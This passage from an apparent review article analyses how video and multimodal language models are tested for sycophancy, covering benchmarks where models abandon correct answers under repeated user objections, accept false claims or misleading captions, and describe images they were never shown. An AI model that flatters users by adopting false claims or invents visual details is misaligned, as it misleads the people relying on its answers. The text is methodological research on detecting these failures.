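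Some models' scores depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 8% of its correct answers through all three messages, but its score rises to 78% if only adopting the false hint counts as a failure. The higher figure overstates how well the model resists false hints, because it had usually abandoned its correct answer before it saw one. When it still held its correct answer at that point, it accepted the hint in most cases. The experiment can't show how it would have responded to the hint in the cases where it had already changed its answer.

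Researchers can avoid depending on a single wording by phrasing the pressure in several ways. Huang and Zhang used nine wordings, some stating the opposite opinion and others only disputing the answer. Models that changed their answers easily under one statement of opinion tended to do so under the others (an average rank correlation of 0.82), and the pattern was about as strong among the civil disputes (0.88). The correlation between the two groups was −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed 38.1 points more often than its control under a fairly confident opinion but only 4.7 points more often under a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. The two groups still differed, though somewhat less sharply, when Huang and Zhang reworded every message and tried 80 new stories. These are text models judging moral questions, so the correlations may not carry over to video, but ViSE also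 found models whose stability depended heavily on the message.

SycEval, a text benchmark, reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. Gupta and colleagues found that a difference in wording could account for much of this result. At the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objection named a particular answer. When they added a named answer to the late objection, models ended on that answer 14 to 49 points more often in the five comparisons they ran. With this difference removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five.

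### Where the changed answers land

Counting how many changed answers match the option the user named helps separate deference from noise. In the guessing example, the 7.5 lost answers spread evenly over three wrong options, so only about 2.5 would match the named option. If nearly all of them matched it, random guessing would be a poor explanation. In Park and Kim's third round, 86% of the changes were to the answer in the hint.

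One in three is too low a benchmark for chance, though, because researchers usually choose tempting wrong answers as targets, and an uncertain model might choose the same option without anyone suggesting it. The fair comparison is how often the model picks that option when asked again neutrally. Counting only switches to the target also misses models that abandon their answer under pressure without adopting the suggested one, as two did in GasVideo-1000.

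Another control places true claims beside false ones. The user names the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others, in identical words. Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice results show why this matters:

| Model | Correct answers lost, no answer named | Correct answers lost, wrong answer named | Wrong answers corrected, no answer named | Wrong answers corrected, right answer named |
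|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 42.4% |

Both models followed the user more often overall when the user named an answer. For Qwen3-4B, the increase came from accepting true claims, while Qwen2.5-3B followed true and false claims alike. An agreement rate that combined true and false claims would make Qwen3-4B look mildly sycophantic, although it accepted corrections more often and was not misled more often.

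### Format and grading

The form of the answer can also affect a model's response. Under pressure, several of the models that Huang and Zhang tested became more likely to answer "no" whatever the question was. Suppose a user insists that the door came before the cup. A drift towards "no" looks like deference if the question is "Did the cup come first?", but like firmness if it is "Did the door come first?" Asking both versions and averaging the results cancels a constant lean towards one word, though only partly when a model already gives the same answer nearly every time.

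The position of a formatting instruction can also affect how often a model gives in to a user's objection. Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a single-letter answer from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The wording also differed slightly between the two positions, and neither change is firmly established on its own, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. A benchmark that uses one fixed template could therefore favour one model over another for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

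Free-form answers avoid the option letters but need a judge, usually another language model. If a video model gave only correct answers and never changed them, but the judge wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, independently each time, the apparent flip rate would be 5%. Researchers can check for such errors by having people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Gupta and colleagues did this with 48 responses. Agreement between the judge and the majority of four annotators was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.63, so some responses had no obvious grade.

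Park and Kim report a kappa of 0.97 between their judge and human graders. They also regraded a sample with a judge from another company and got almost the same ranking of models. The human comparison is the more useful check on a flip rate, because two judges that are equally harsh on every model will agree on the ranking and still get the flip rates wrong.

### When changing is right

None of these controls settles whether a model should have changed its answer. Suppose it is 80% sure that the cup came first and the only alternative is the door. A user who is right 90% of the time on such questions, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, says that it was the door. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in the cup should become

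P(cup | user says door) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 4/13 ≈ 31%

The model should now answer "door". If the cup did come first, the experimenter will record a flip, even though the model made the best use of the evidence it had. Over 100 such questions, a well-calibrated model starts with 80 right. The user wrongly disputes 8 of those and rightly disputes 18 of the other 20. A model that follows the formula loses 8 correct answers and gains 18, so its accuracy rises to 90% with a flip rate of 10%.

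The calculation depends on the user being reliable and having independent information. Someone who was in the room may meet both conditions, but someone who misread the same blurred frames as the model does not, so their objection should count for less. Most benchmarks also remove the link between what the user claims and what is true. A simulated professor who disputes every correct answer is never right, so a model that treated the professor as an expert would score very badly.

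The question "Are you sure?" contains no alternative answer and no observation, so it is evidence of a mistake only if people ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. If they ask equally often after both, the model's confidence in "cup" should stay at 80%. If they ask twice as often after wrong answers, the odds on "cup" fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or about 67%, and "cup" is still the better answer. With only two options, the model should switch only if people ask more than four times as often after wrong answers.

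Kumaran and colleagues compared text models with this kind of calculation by giving them advice from an imaginary second model of stated accuracy. The models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule does not justify. (*BASIL* (2025) uses the same rule to assess whether text models revise their beliefs rationally.)

Some deference may still come from treating claims as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four commercial text models adopted a false answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. The models followed a user's false belief about equally often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if deference serves only to please the user. The experiments also show that a low rate of deference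 can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections.

Defeasible Video Entailment tests whether models recognise information that should change a conclusion about a video. "Defeasible" means open to revision. In *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters—or Double-Down*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a model a clip, a hypothesis about it and a written update consistent with the clip. The update is a "strengthener" if it would make the hypothesis seem more likely to a person and a "weakener" if it would make it seem less likely. If the hypothesis is that the person with the cup is leaving home, "He was only letting the cat in" would be a weakener.

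To build the test, annotators took clips from television and film, cut out the part that settled the hypothesis, and described in a sentence what it had shown. That sentence is the update, and it supplies evidence that the remaining footage lacks. Half of the 986 updates strengthen the hypothesis and half weaken it. Six versions of older video models scored between 52.7% and 72.8%, where guessing would give 50%. One version of VideoLLaMA2 labelled 95% of the updates as strengtheners, so it missed nearly all of those that weakened a hypothesis. Accuracy rose to between 76.6% and 78.8% when each model argued for both labels and a separate language model used a transcript to help choose between the arguments.

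In this task, a model labels the direction of an update's effect, which it could do correctly without revising an answer of its own. The task also excludes, by definition, updates that contradict the clip. It therefore covers cases where a model should use what it is told, and a test of false claims is still needed for cases where it should not.

### Longer conversations

Most of these experiments end after one or two objections, but a real user can keep arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user reads each reply, picks one of 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence argument. A judge records a collapse when the model under test asserts the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The test uses only text, with 100 questions based on false facts and 100 based on stereotypes.

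| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which these models never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score.

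A five-turn test would have missed many of these collapses. But a cumulative rate can't fall as a conversation gets longer, so wrongly recorded collapses add up. If the judge recorded a false collapse in 1% of turns, a model that never gave way would still have a cumulative rate of 22% by turn 25. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled turns, but half of those were turns it had marked as collapses, so the figure does not give its error rate on ordinary turns. The low stereotype scores are therefore less certain than the high scores on false facts, which are too large for a 1% error rate to explain.

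Conversation length is also only part of the cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false-fact questions by turn 5 with the adaptive user, compared with 20% with a fixed script. This may help explain why repeating objections up to five times added so little in MM-SY, the photograph benchmark. None of the simulated users tested re-asked the question neutrally instead of arguing, so the share of collapses due to repetition alone is unknown.

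Nobody has tested whether the pattern carries over to video. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, notes that work on sustained pressure over many turns has used only text. In a long argument about a clip, the frames stay the same while the text disputing them grows, and nobody has measured how much the frames still influence the answer by the twenty-fifth turn.

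## Does the video still matter once the prompt suggests an answer?

An experimenter can measure how much a video influences an answer by replacing the frames and keeping the prompt the same. Suppose a model answers that the cup appeared before the door, and gives the same answer when a black screen replaces the clip. The words alone were then enough to produce the answer, though the model may still have used the clip when it had one. What we can conclude from an unchanged answer depends on what replaces the video.

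| Replacement | What a model that relies on the video should do | What an unchanged answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Point out that the video is missing | Whether the model used the video when it had one |
| Black frames | Report a blank screen | The same |
| Random noise | Report that nothing is recognisable | The same, and whether such unfamiliar input confused the model |
| An unrelated clip | Report that the clip doesn't show the action | Whether the model noticed the mismatch but felt bound to pick an option |
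| The same segments in a new order | Give the new order | Whether the model missed the order or went with its expectations |
| A copy with one deciding detail changed | Change its answer | Whether the model missed the change or disregarded it |

Reordered and edited videos show a new correct answer. In the other cases, the correct response is that the video doesn't show enough to answer the question, so a low score may partly reflect a model's tendency to answer anyway.

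### Questions without pictures

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image attached. More than 60% of the time on average, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt. The researchers call these descriptions "mirages". Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported a Texas number plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

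They also ran four models on six benchmarks, two of which consist of video questions, with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The measure is a plain ratio, A₀/A₁, where A₀ is accuracy without pictures and A₁ is accuracy with them, and it makes no allowance for luck. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions and then guesses blindly would keep 25/80, or 31%, of its accuracy. On yes/no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, it would keep 63%. If *c* is the score from guessing, a fairer ratio is

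(A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

On four-option questions, a model that scores 60% without pictures and 80% with them has a plain ratio of 75%, or 64% after correcting for guessing.

The same paper's raw counts for three models on three of the benchmarks give plain ratios of 47% to 75%, averaging 63%. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of the microscopy questions correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added more than the text alone provided. This conflicts with the paper's statement that text contributed more in every pairing, though the counts may come from separate runs.

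The paper also contains good evidence that models use images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the 428 questions that remained from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic problems, the same models scored between 67% and 73% with the images. Those scores are too high to be luck, since all three models had got these questions wrong from the text alone.

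On the 240 remaining microscopy questions, however, they scored 15% to 23%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. The filter probably accounts for part of this drop. It removes questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one, so the remaining set is unusually hard for a model that uses text at all.

The score without images also depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present. Whatever the reason, a baseline in which the model is told that the image is missing may underestimate how well it can score from the text alone.

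*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the written answer. If the training images add little to what the questions already reveal about the answers, a model that ignores the images has almost the lowest achievable loss, and more data of the same kind won't separate it from a model that uses them. But the benefit of images varied widely across the paper's ten domains, where they raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

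### Recipes in the wrong order

The cooking experiment in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* used black frames and unrelated first-person videos as well as recipes with reordered steps. The researchers asked four-option questions about the first action, the last action or the order of the steps. When the video was black or unrelated, one option was that it did not show the answer.

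| | Black frames | Unrelated video | Reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100.0% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 18.1% | 20.5% | 17.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually named a cooking step when the screen was black, but it answered correctly for 69% of the reordered videos. A model that invents an answer for a blank video can therefore still follow a real one. GPT-5-nano recognised most blank videos but scored near chance on the reordered ones. On the black-frame test alone, GPT-5-nano would seem to rely on the video far more than Gemini, but the reordering test gives the opposite ranking.

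On reordered videos, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was following the recipe and not merely guessing. The errors support this, since at least 56% of them followed the usual order for every model. Random errors would have done so about 33% of the time, because only one of the three wrong options followed that order.

Two details call for some caution. Gemini's score on black videos fell from 9.3% at ten seconds to 1.0% at 45 seconds, so the video's length affects the result. Every model also scored about three points higher on unrelated videos than on reordered ones. Such a regular gap is strange because the two tasks require different kinds of answer, and the paper doesn't explain it.

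### A false claim from a self-described expert

REVEAL also tests prompts that contain a claim. For 186 first-person videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote pairs of statements, one true and one subtly false. The false version swapped the order of two events, replaced an action with a similar one ("slicing" with "mincing"), reversed a change such as opening a drawer, or altered an object's colour or material. A simulated user claimed to have studied the video carefully, stated the false version and asked the model being tested to agree or disagree.

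Humans rejected 89.6% of the false statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. GPT-5-nano rejected 48.1%, Qwen3-VL-235B 41.0% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B about 26%. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate rose from 29.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 38.6% for the 72-billion-parameter one. The results changed little when the smaller Qwen model wrote the statements instead of Gemini, so Gemini's lead doesn't come from having written its own test. Five people checked 400 of Gemini's false statements and unanimously judged 96% of them false.

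The main weakness is that the scores cover only false claims. A model that always answered "disagree" would score 100% without any video. The researchers generated a true counterpart for every false statement, but the evaluation prompt uses only the false ones. The researchers list this missing control among their limitations.

What matters for use of the video is the difference between two acceptance rates:

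D = (share of true claims accepted) − (share of false claims accepted)

Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 59% of the false claims. If it would also accept 59% of the true ones, D is zero and the video made no difference to its agreement. But D is 40 points if it would accept 99% of the true ones, which would mean the video mattered a good deal even though the model agreed with false claims far too often. Cao and colleagues' pairs of clips provided this comparison, and D for Molmo2-8B was only 12 points.

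Ten of the eleven models in this test scored below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. This shows a bias towards agreement, but not necessarily deference to the user, since a model may tend to answer "agree" to any statement. The test also doesn't establish that the models could tell slicing from mincing when nobody had made a claim. Even humans scored only 80% on such substitutions.

Before instruction tuning (training on example instructions and responses), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL rejected 37.8% of the false claims, compared with 29.1% afterwards. The 2-billion-parameter version rejected 32.4% before and 25.7% afterwards. The researchers interpret this as a sign that instruction tuning increases deference. That is plausible, but a base model that follows the question less well may answer more haphazardly, which would also move its score towards 50%. Testing with true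 claims would also help to check this, because a more haphazard model would reject more of those as well.

### Comparing a real video with static

The most striking claim in REVEAL is that under a sufficiently leading prompt, replacing the video with static hardly changes the output. To test this, the researchers looked at the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to every possible first token of its reply. They compared these probabilities for a real video and a replacement using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

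KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the probability of token *x* with the real video, and Q(x) is its probability with the replacement. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the model gives "cup" a probability of 90% and "door" 10% with the real clip, and 50% each with black frames. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

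0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The appendix gives results for four prompts of increasing strength, together with the share of the model's attention that went to the video:

| Prompt | KL, real against black | KL, real against noise | Attention on the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.27 | 1.98 | 24.6% |
| Weak suggestion | 2.06 | not reported | 21.6% |
| Strong suggestion | 2.24 | not reported | 20.1% |
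| Assertive | 0.48 | 0.10 | 11.8% |

With the assertive prompt, the real video and the black frames also led to the same written answer. The researchers conclude that the video had no causal effect. Replacing the video is a real intervention, so the low values show that it changed these probabilities much less under the assertive prompt, but the values are not zero. In the two-answer example, a drop in the probability of "cup" from 90% to 72% gives a divergence of about 0.10. A drop from 90% to 44%, which would make "door" the likelier answer, gives about 0.48.

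The prompts also differ in format. The neutral prompt was an open question about what was happening in the video. The leading prompt asked for the last action and listed four recipe steps, ending with "serve". An answer to the open question can begin in many ways, and a sensible reply to a black screen begins differently from a description of someone cooking. An answer to the leading question usually begins with one of a few option labels or action words, and none of the options let the model report a blank screen. Some of the fall in divergence may therefore come from the format.

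The comparison is also hard to interpret if the real video did end with someone serving the dish. The model could then answer "serve" for the real video because it saw the serving, and for black frames because it relied on the recipe, so its outputs would be nearly the same even though it had used the real video. A better test would keep the leading question and its options but show two real clips with different last actions. If the probabilities still hardly changed, neither format nor coincidence would explain the result.

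The experiment covers one model, and the graded comparison uses the same real video throughout. It shows that a prompt can greatly reduce a video's influence, but not how often ordinary leading questions do so.

### What attention can show

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. At each layer, the model updates a token using a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The weights add up to one, so researchers can calculate what share of them falls on the video:

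αₗ = (1/H) Σₕ Σ_{i in video} aₗ,ₕ(i)

Here *H* is the number of attention heads that work in parallel at layer *l*, and aₗ,ₕ(i) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *i* when the model prepares its answer.

REVEAL measured the share of attention on the video in three models of the Qwen family, with neutral questions and with false claims. The false claims reduced this share in all three models, by an average of 1.9 percentage points across the 28 layers in the base model and about 5.3 points in the instruction-tuned ones. In the tuned models, the reduction was close to zero in the first layers and reached about 15 points by the last. In the separate experiment with recipe questions, the layer that attended most to the video put 70.6% of its attention there under the neutral prompt and 35.2% under the leading one.

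Part of this shift in attention could come from the longer prompt alone. Suppose a model gives each of 900 video tokens and 100 text tokens the same weight, so the video gets 90% of the attention. If the user adds a 100-token claim, the video's share falls to 900/1,100, or about 82%, even though the model still weights every token equally. A neutral prompt of the same length would control for this. But prompt length doesn't easily explain the more interesting result, that the tuned models' attention shifted nearly three times as much as the base model's.

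Even a real shift in attention may not mean the model used less visual information. By the later layers, the text tokens can contain information that earlier layers took from the video, so a model that attends to text may still be using information from the video. The researchers acknowledge that attention is only correlational and suggest blocking it at particular layers to see whether the answer changes. The sample size is also unclear, because the appendix mentions 300 videos in its method but "all three videos" in its results.

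### Evidence that fades and evidence that never arrives

A model can fail to follow a video because it never forms a usable representation of the deciding fact, or because it loses that information before it answers. To distinguish these cases, REVEAL trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at several stages of processing.

Using the vision encoder's output, a classifier correctly identified whether a video ran forwards or backwards 73.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was about 67% in the language model's early layers and between 51% and 53% in the late ones. This drop fits with models describing a reversed video of a melting candle as if it were playing forwards. But in the language model's layers, the classifier used only the last video token, so the information about direction may have moved to other tokens instead of disappearing.

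For camera movements, the classifier reached only 39.3% at the vision encoder and did no better at later stages, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On a six-option test of camera movements, eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 98% for humans. If one of these models agreed with a user's false claim about a camera movement, that would be weak evidence of deference, because the model could barely identify the movement anyway.

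In another experiment, the researchers split each video frame into four, each showing different narrow strips of the scene on a black background. This should not have changed the answer to any question. People kept at least 92% of their correct answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on temporal questions fell from 74% to 8%, and GPT-5-nano's from 57% to 19%. Both models could choose "cannot determine", so they may have abstained on some of the questions they no longer got right.

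Strange-looking input could also explain the difficulty, so the researchers tested this by cutting still images into quarters. Gemini answered 76% of the questions correctly when the four quarters appeared together in a grid, but 40% when they appeared one after another. The evidence was the same in both cases, so a good part of the difficulty lies in combining it across time.

Models were also weakest on timing when the researchers tampered with everyday videos and asked them to find the problem. Gemini noticed 91.3% of spatial changes, such as a colour tint or an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a missing section. Instruction-tuned models did no worse than base models on this task, so if instruction tuning weakens reliance on video, it seems to do so only when the prompt contains a user's claim.

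### Changing one detail

Black frames and noise remove nearly all the visual information. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 687 pairs of still images that differ in one detail, such as the number of objects or the angle of a mirror, so that the same question has a different answer for each image. Most pairs are computer-generated puzzles, and the rest come from an existing set of visual mathematics problems.

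They report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gets both images right, and a "collapse rate". The collapse rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer for both images, counting only pairs in which it gets at least one right. Random guessing among four options would give a collapse rate of 2/7, or about 29%.

In the main test, the model sees each image in a separate conversation. In a second version, the model answers a question about the first image, then gets the edited image and the same question in the same conversation.

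| Model | Pair accuracy, separate | Collapse rate, separate | Pair accuracy, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The newer models usually change their answer when the deciding detail changes. GPT-5.5, which Zhu and colleagues tested only in separate conversations, had a pair accuracy of 78.6% and a collapse rate of 5.8%. The newest models in REVEAL date from 2025, so its results may not describe current ones. But Zhu and colleagues used still images, and REVEAL's models had the most trouble with time.

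The two measures can also diverge. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, but got both images right in only 41.6% of pairs. It seldom repeated an answer, yet its answers were often wrong. (A missing answer doesn't count as a collapse, which can also keep the rate low.)

Nobody disputes the model's answer in the second version, but its accuracy can still fall sharply. Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy dropped by 31 points, although GPT-4o's improved. In 39% of the relevant cases, Qwen3.6-Plus stuck to its first answer after the image had changed, so an earlier answer can compete with new visual evidence even without pressure from a user. The first image is still in the conversation, though, so some models may have mixed up the two images. Showing both images without asking about the first would help separate these explanations.

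When a model repeats its answer after the video is edited, it may have failed to detect the edit, or detected it but failed to use it. Zhu and colleagues found that models repeated their answers less often when the edits were easier to see, so at least some of the failures come from not detecting the edit.

### Right answer, wrong moment

Another way to check whether an answer is based on the video is to ask the model where the evidence is. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer a question, give the time of the evidence and identify the objects that support the answer. Human annotators had marked the correct times and outlined the objects.

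In one example, a man falls because his ladder slips backwards, and the evidence appears between 8.6 and 11 seconds into the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the right reason but placed the evidence between 8 and 9 seconds. The two intervals overlap by 0.4 seconds and together span 3 seconds, so their match by the standard measure (overlap divided by combined span) is only 13%.

Across 2,706 questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 83.7% correctly but scored only 49.9 out of 100 for timing and 44.0 for outlining the right objects. The outlining score partly reflects the method, because Gemini described each object in words and a separate program turned the description into an outline. On a sample of 100 questions, that program scored only 44.7 even when people wrote the descriptions, and 25.6 with Gemini's, so both the program and Gemini's descriptions lowered the score.

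A multiple-choice version with 1,298 other questions avoids the outlining program. The model chooses the answer, the time and the object from lists.

| | Answer | Time | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.6% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 66.0% | 23.4% |

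The first three models answered about equally well, but o3 was much better at picking the object than the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was much better at picking the time. Answer accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can point to its evidence. A model could also use an object without being able to pick out its outline, so failing to point to the evidence doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored it.

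Wang and colleagues edited the videos for 200 questions, pixelating either the objects that people had marked as evidence or other, randomly chosen regions. Pixelating the evidence reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 81.3% to 61.1%, whereas pixelating other regions reduced it only to 76.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 58.3% and 73.7%, respectively. If the marked objects were larger than the random regions, size may explain some of the difference. Even so, the test gives fairly direct evidence that both models used the marked objects for some of their answers, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had picked the right object only 36% of the time in the multiple-choice test. The prompts in this experiment did not suggest a wrong answer. Repeating it with a misleading claim in the prompt would show how much of the roughly 20-point drop remains.

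## Can text mislead a model when nobody is arguing with it?

Replacing the video shows how much the pictures matter under a given prompt. The reverse experiment keeps the scene and the question fixed and changes only the other text given to the model. Tests of social pressure do this too, but in this experiment none of the text disputes what the model has said. If the answer still moves away from what the video shows, text can override pictures without social pressure.

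The added text can be a caption on the video, earlier turns of the conversation, or background information about the user. Sometimes the answer should change with the text. If a user asks "What did he do with it?", the answer should depend on whether the previous turn was about the cup or the door. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance whether the added text is true, false, irrelevant or needed to understand the question.

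### A false caption

In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each test video. One has no caption that makes a claim about the scene, one has an accurate caption, and one has a misleading caption that differs from the accurate one in a single fact, such as whether someone is walking or running, or whether an attempt succeeds or fails. The benchmark has 5,063 such cases, built from 2,811 videos ranging from short clips to hour-long recordings.

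For each case, the researchers fixed the question, the correct answer and the target option before GPT-5.5 designed a caption in the style of the video. A program then drew both versions of the caption with the same design, position and timing. The caption appears around the moment that shows the answer but doesn't cover the evidence. If a video already had a claim in its title, the researchers erased that claim.

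They also reworded or dropped questions that a caption could legitimately answer. "What is the price?" might refer to a price in the caption, whereas "the price on the shelf tag" can only refer to the scene. The prompt never mentions the caption or tells the model to ignore text on the screen.

The eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy without a caption, 98.5% with an accurate caption and 51.9% with a misleading one. Of the answers that were correct without a caption, 42.8% changed to the target option when the caption was misleading, and 0.6% changed to another wrong answer.

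A loss of this size can't be explained by the model guessing again on questions it had guessed the first time. On four-option questions, a model with 90% accuracy would lose only about 3% of its correct answers that way.

Without a caption, the target options already accounted for about two thirds of the models' errors. With the misleading caption, they accounted for about 99% of the newly wrong answers, so the caption steered the models toward those options as well as making them less accurate.

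The accurate caption controls for the presence of text on the screen, which could distract a model regardless of content. It looked the same as the misleading caption and appeared at the same time, but with it no more than about 1% of correct answers moved to the target option for any kind of fact. However, an accurate caption also gives away the answer, which could hide some distraction. An irrelevant caption would measure that distraction separately.

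The accurate captions also show how much the models relied on what they saw. These captions corrected about 85% of the answers that had been wrong (a net figure calculated from the averages), while the misleading captions overturned 43% of the answers that had been right. The models therefore followed captions about half as often when that meant giving up a correct answer. Some of this difference may be due to confidence, since a model is probably less sure of its wrong answers.

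### Similar accuracy, different resistance

The flip rate in this table counts only switches to the target option.

| Model | No caption | Accurate caption | Misleading caption | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 90.9% | 96.8% | 70.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 92.5% | 98.0% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5% | 99.3% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
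| Gemma-4-31B | 83.9% | 97.2% | 47.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 99.2% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 98.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 92.7% | 99.3% | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 91.3% | 99.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.6% | 97.2% | 38.2% | 52.7% |

Seed 2.1 Pro was the most accurate model without a caption, less than one percentage point ahead of Gemini-3.5-Flash. But it lost 46.8% of its correct answers when given misleading captions, compared with 26.5% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Model size made little difference. The largest Qwen3.5 model has more than 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet their flip rates are within two percentage points of each other.

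The two Gemini models also made less use of accurate captions. The table's figures imply that accurate captions corrected a net 73% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's errors and 65% of Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's, compared with 83% to 91% for the other nine models. Part of their resistance to false captions may therefore come from relying less on all captions, rather than from being better at telling true ones from false ones.

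Each model processed the videos with its developer's recommended settings, so the models may have received different frames. If a caption appears only between the frames a model receives, it can't mislead the model, and the model also can't check a caption against evidence it misses in this way. The gains from accurate captions suggest that all the models usually received the caption, but the differences between models still reflect frame sampling as well as how they weigh the evidence.

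### Which facts give way

Zhu and colleagues sorted the cases into 14 kinds of fact. Captions overturned 72.1% of correct answers about whether an event happened or how it turned out, 64.6% about comparisons, 57.5% about causes, and 55.2% about counts and membership. The rates were much lower for numbers on a display (21.7%) and text in the scene (21.0%), and lowest for what the video as a whole was about (7.7%).

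The researchers suggest that models are more susceptible when a question requires reasoning and not just reading. Most of the results fit this, but questions about order, time, duration and frequency had a flip rate of 26.2%, below the 29.2% for recognising an object or place. The amount of visual evidence against the caption may also matter. A caption that misstates the subject of a whole video conflicts with nearly every frame, whereas one that misstates whether an attempt succeeded may conflict with only a few. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the 14 groups contain different videos, which could also affect the rates.

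### How models explain following the caption

The researchers also examined 600 reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. For each model, they took 100 cases in which the misleading caption changed a correct answer to the target option and 100 in which the answer stayed correct. GPT-5.5 labelled how each trace used the caption, without being told which group the trace came from.

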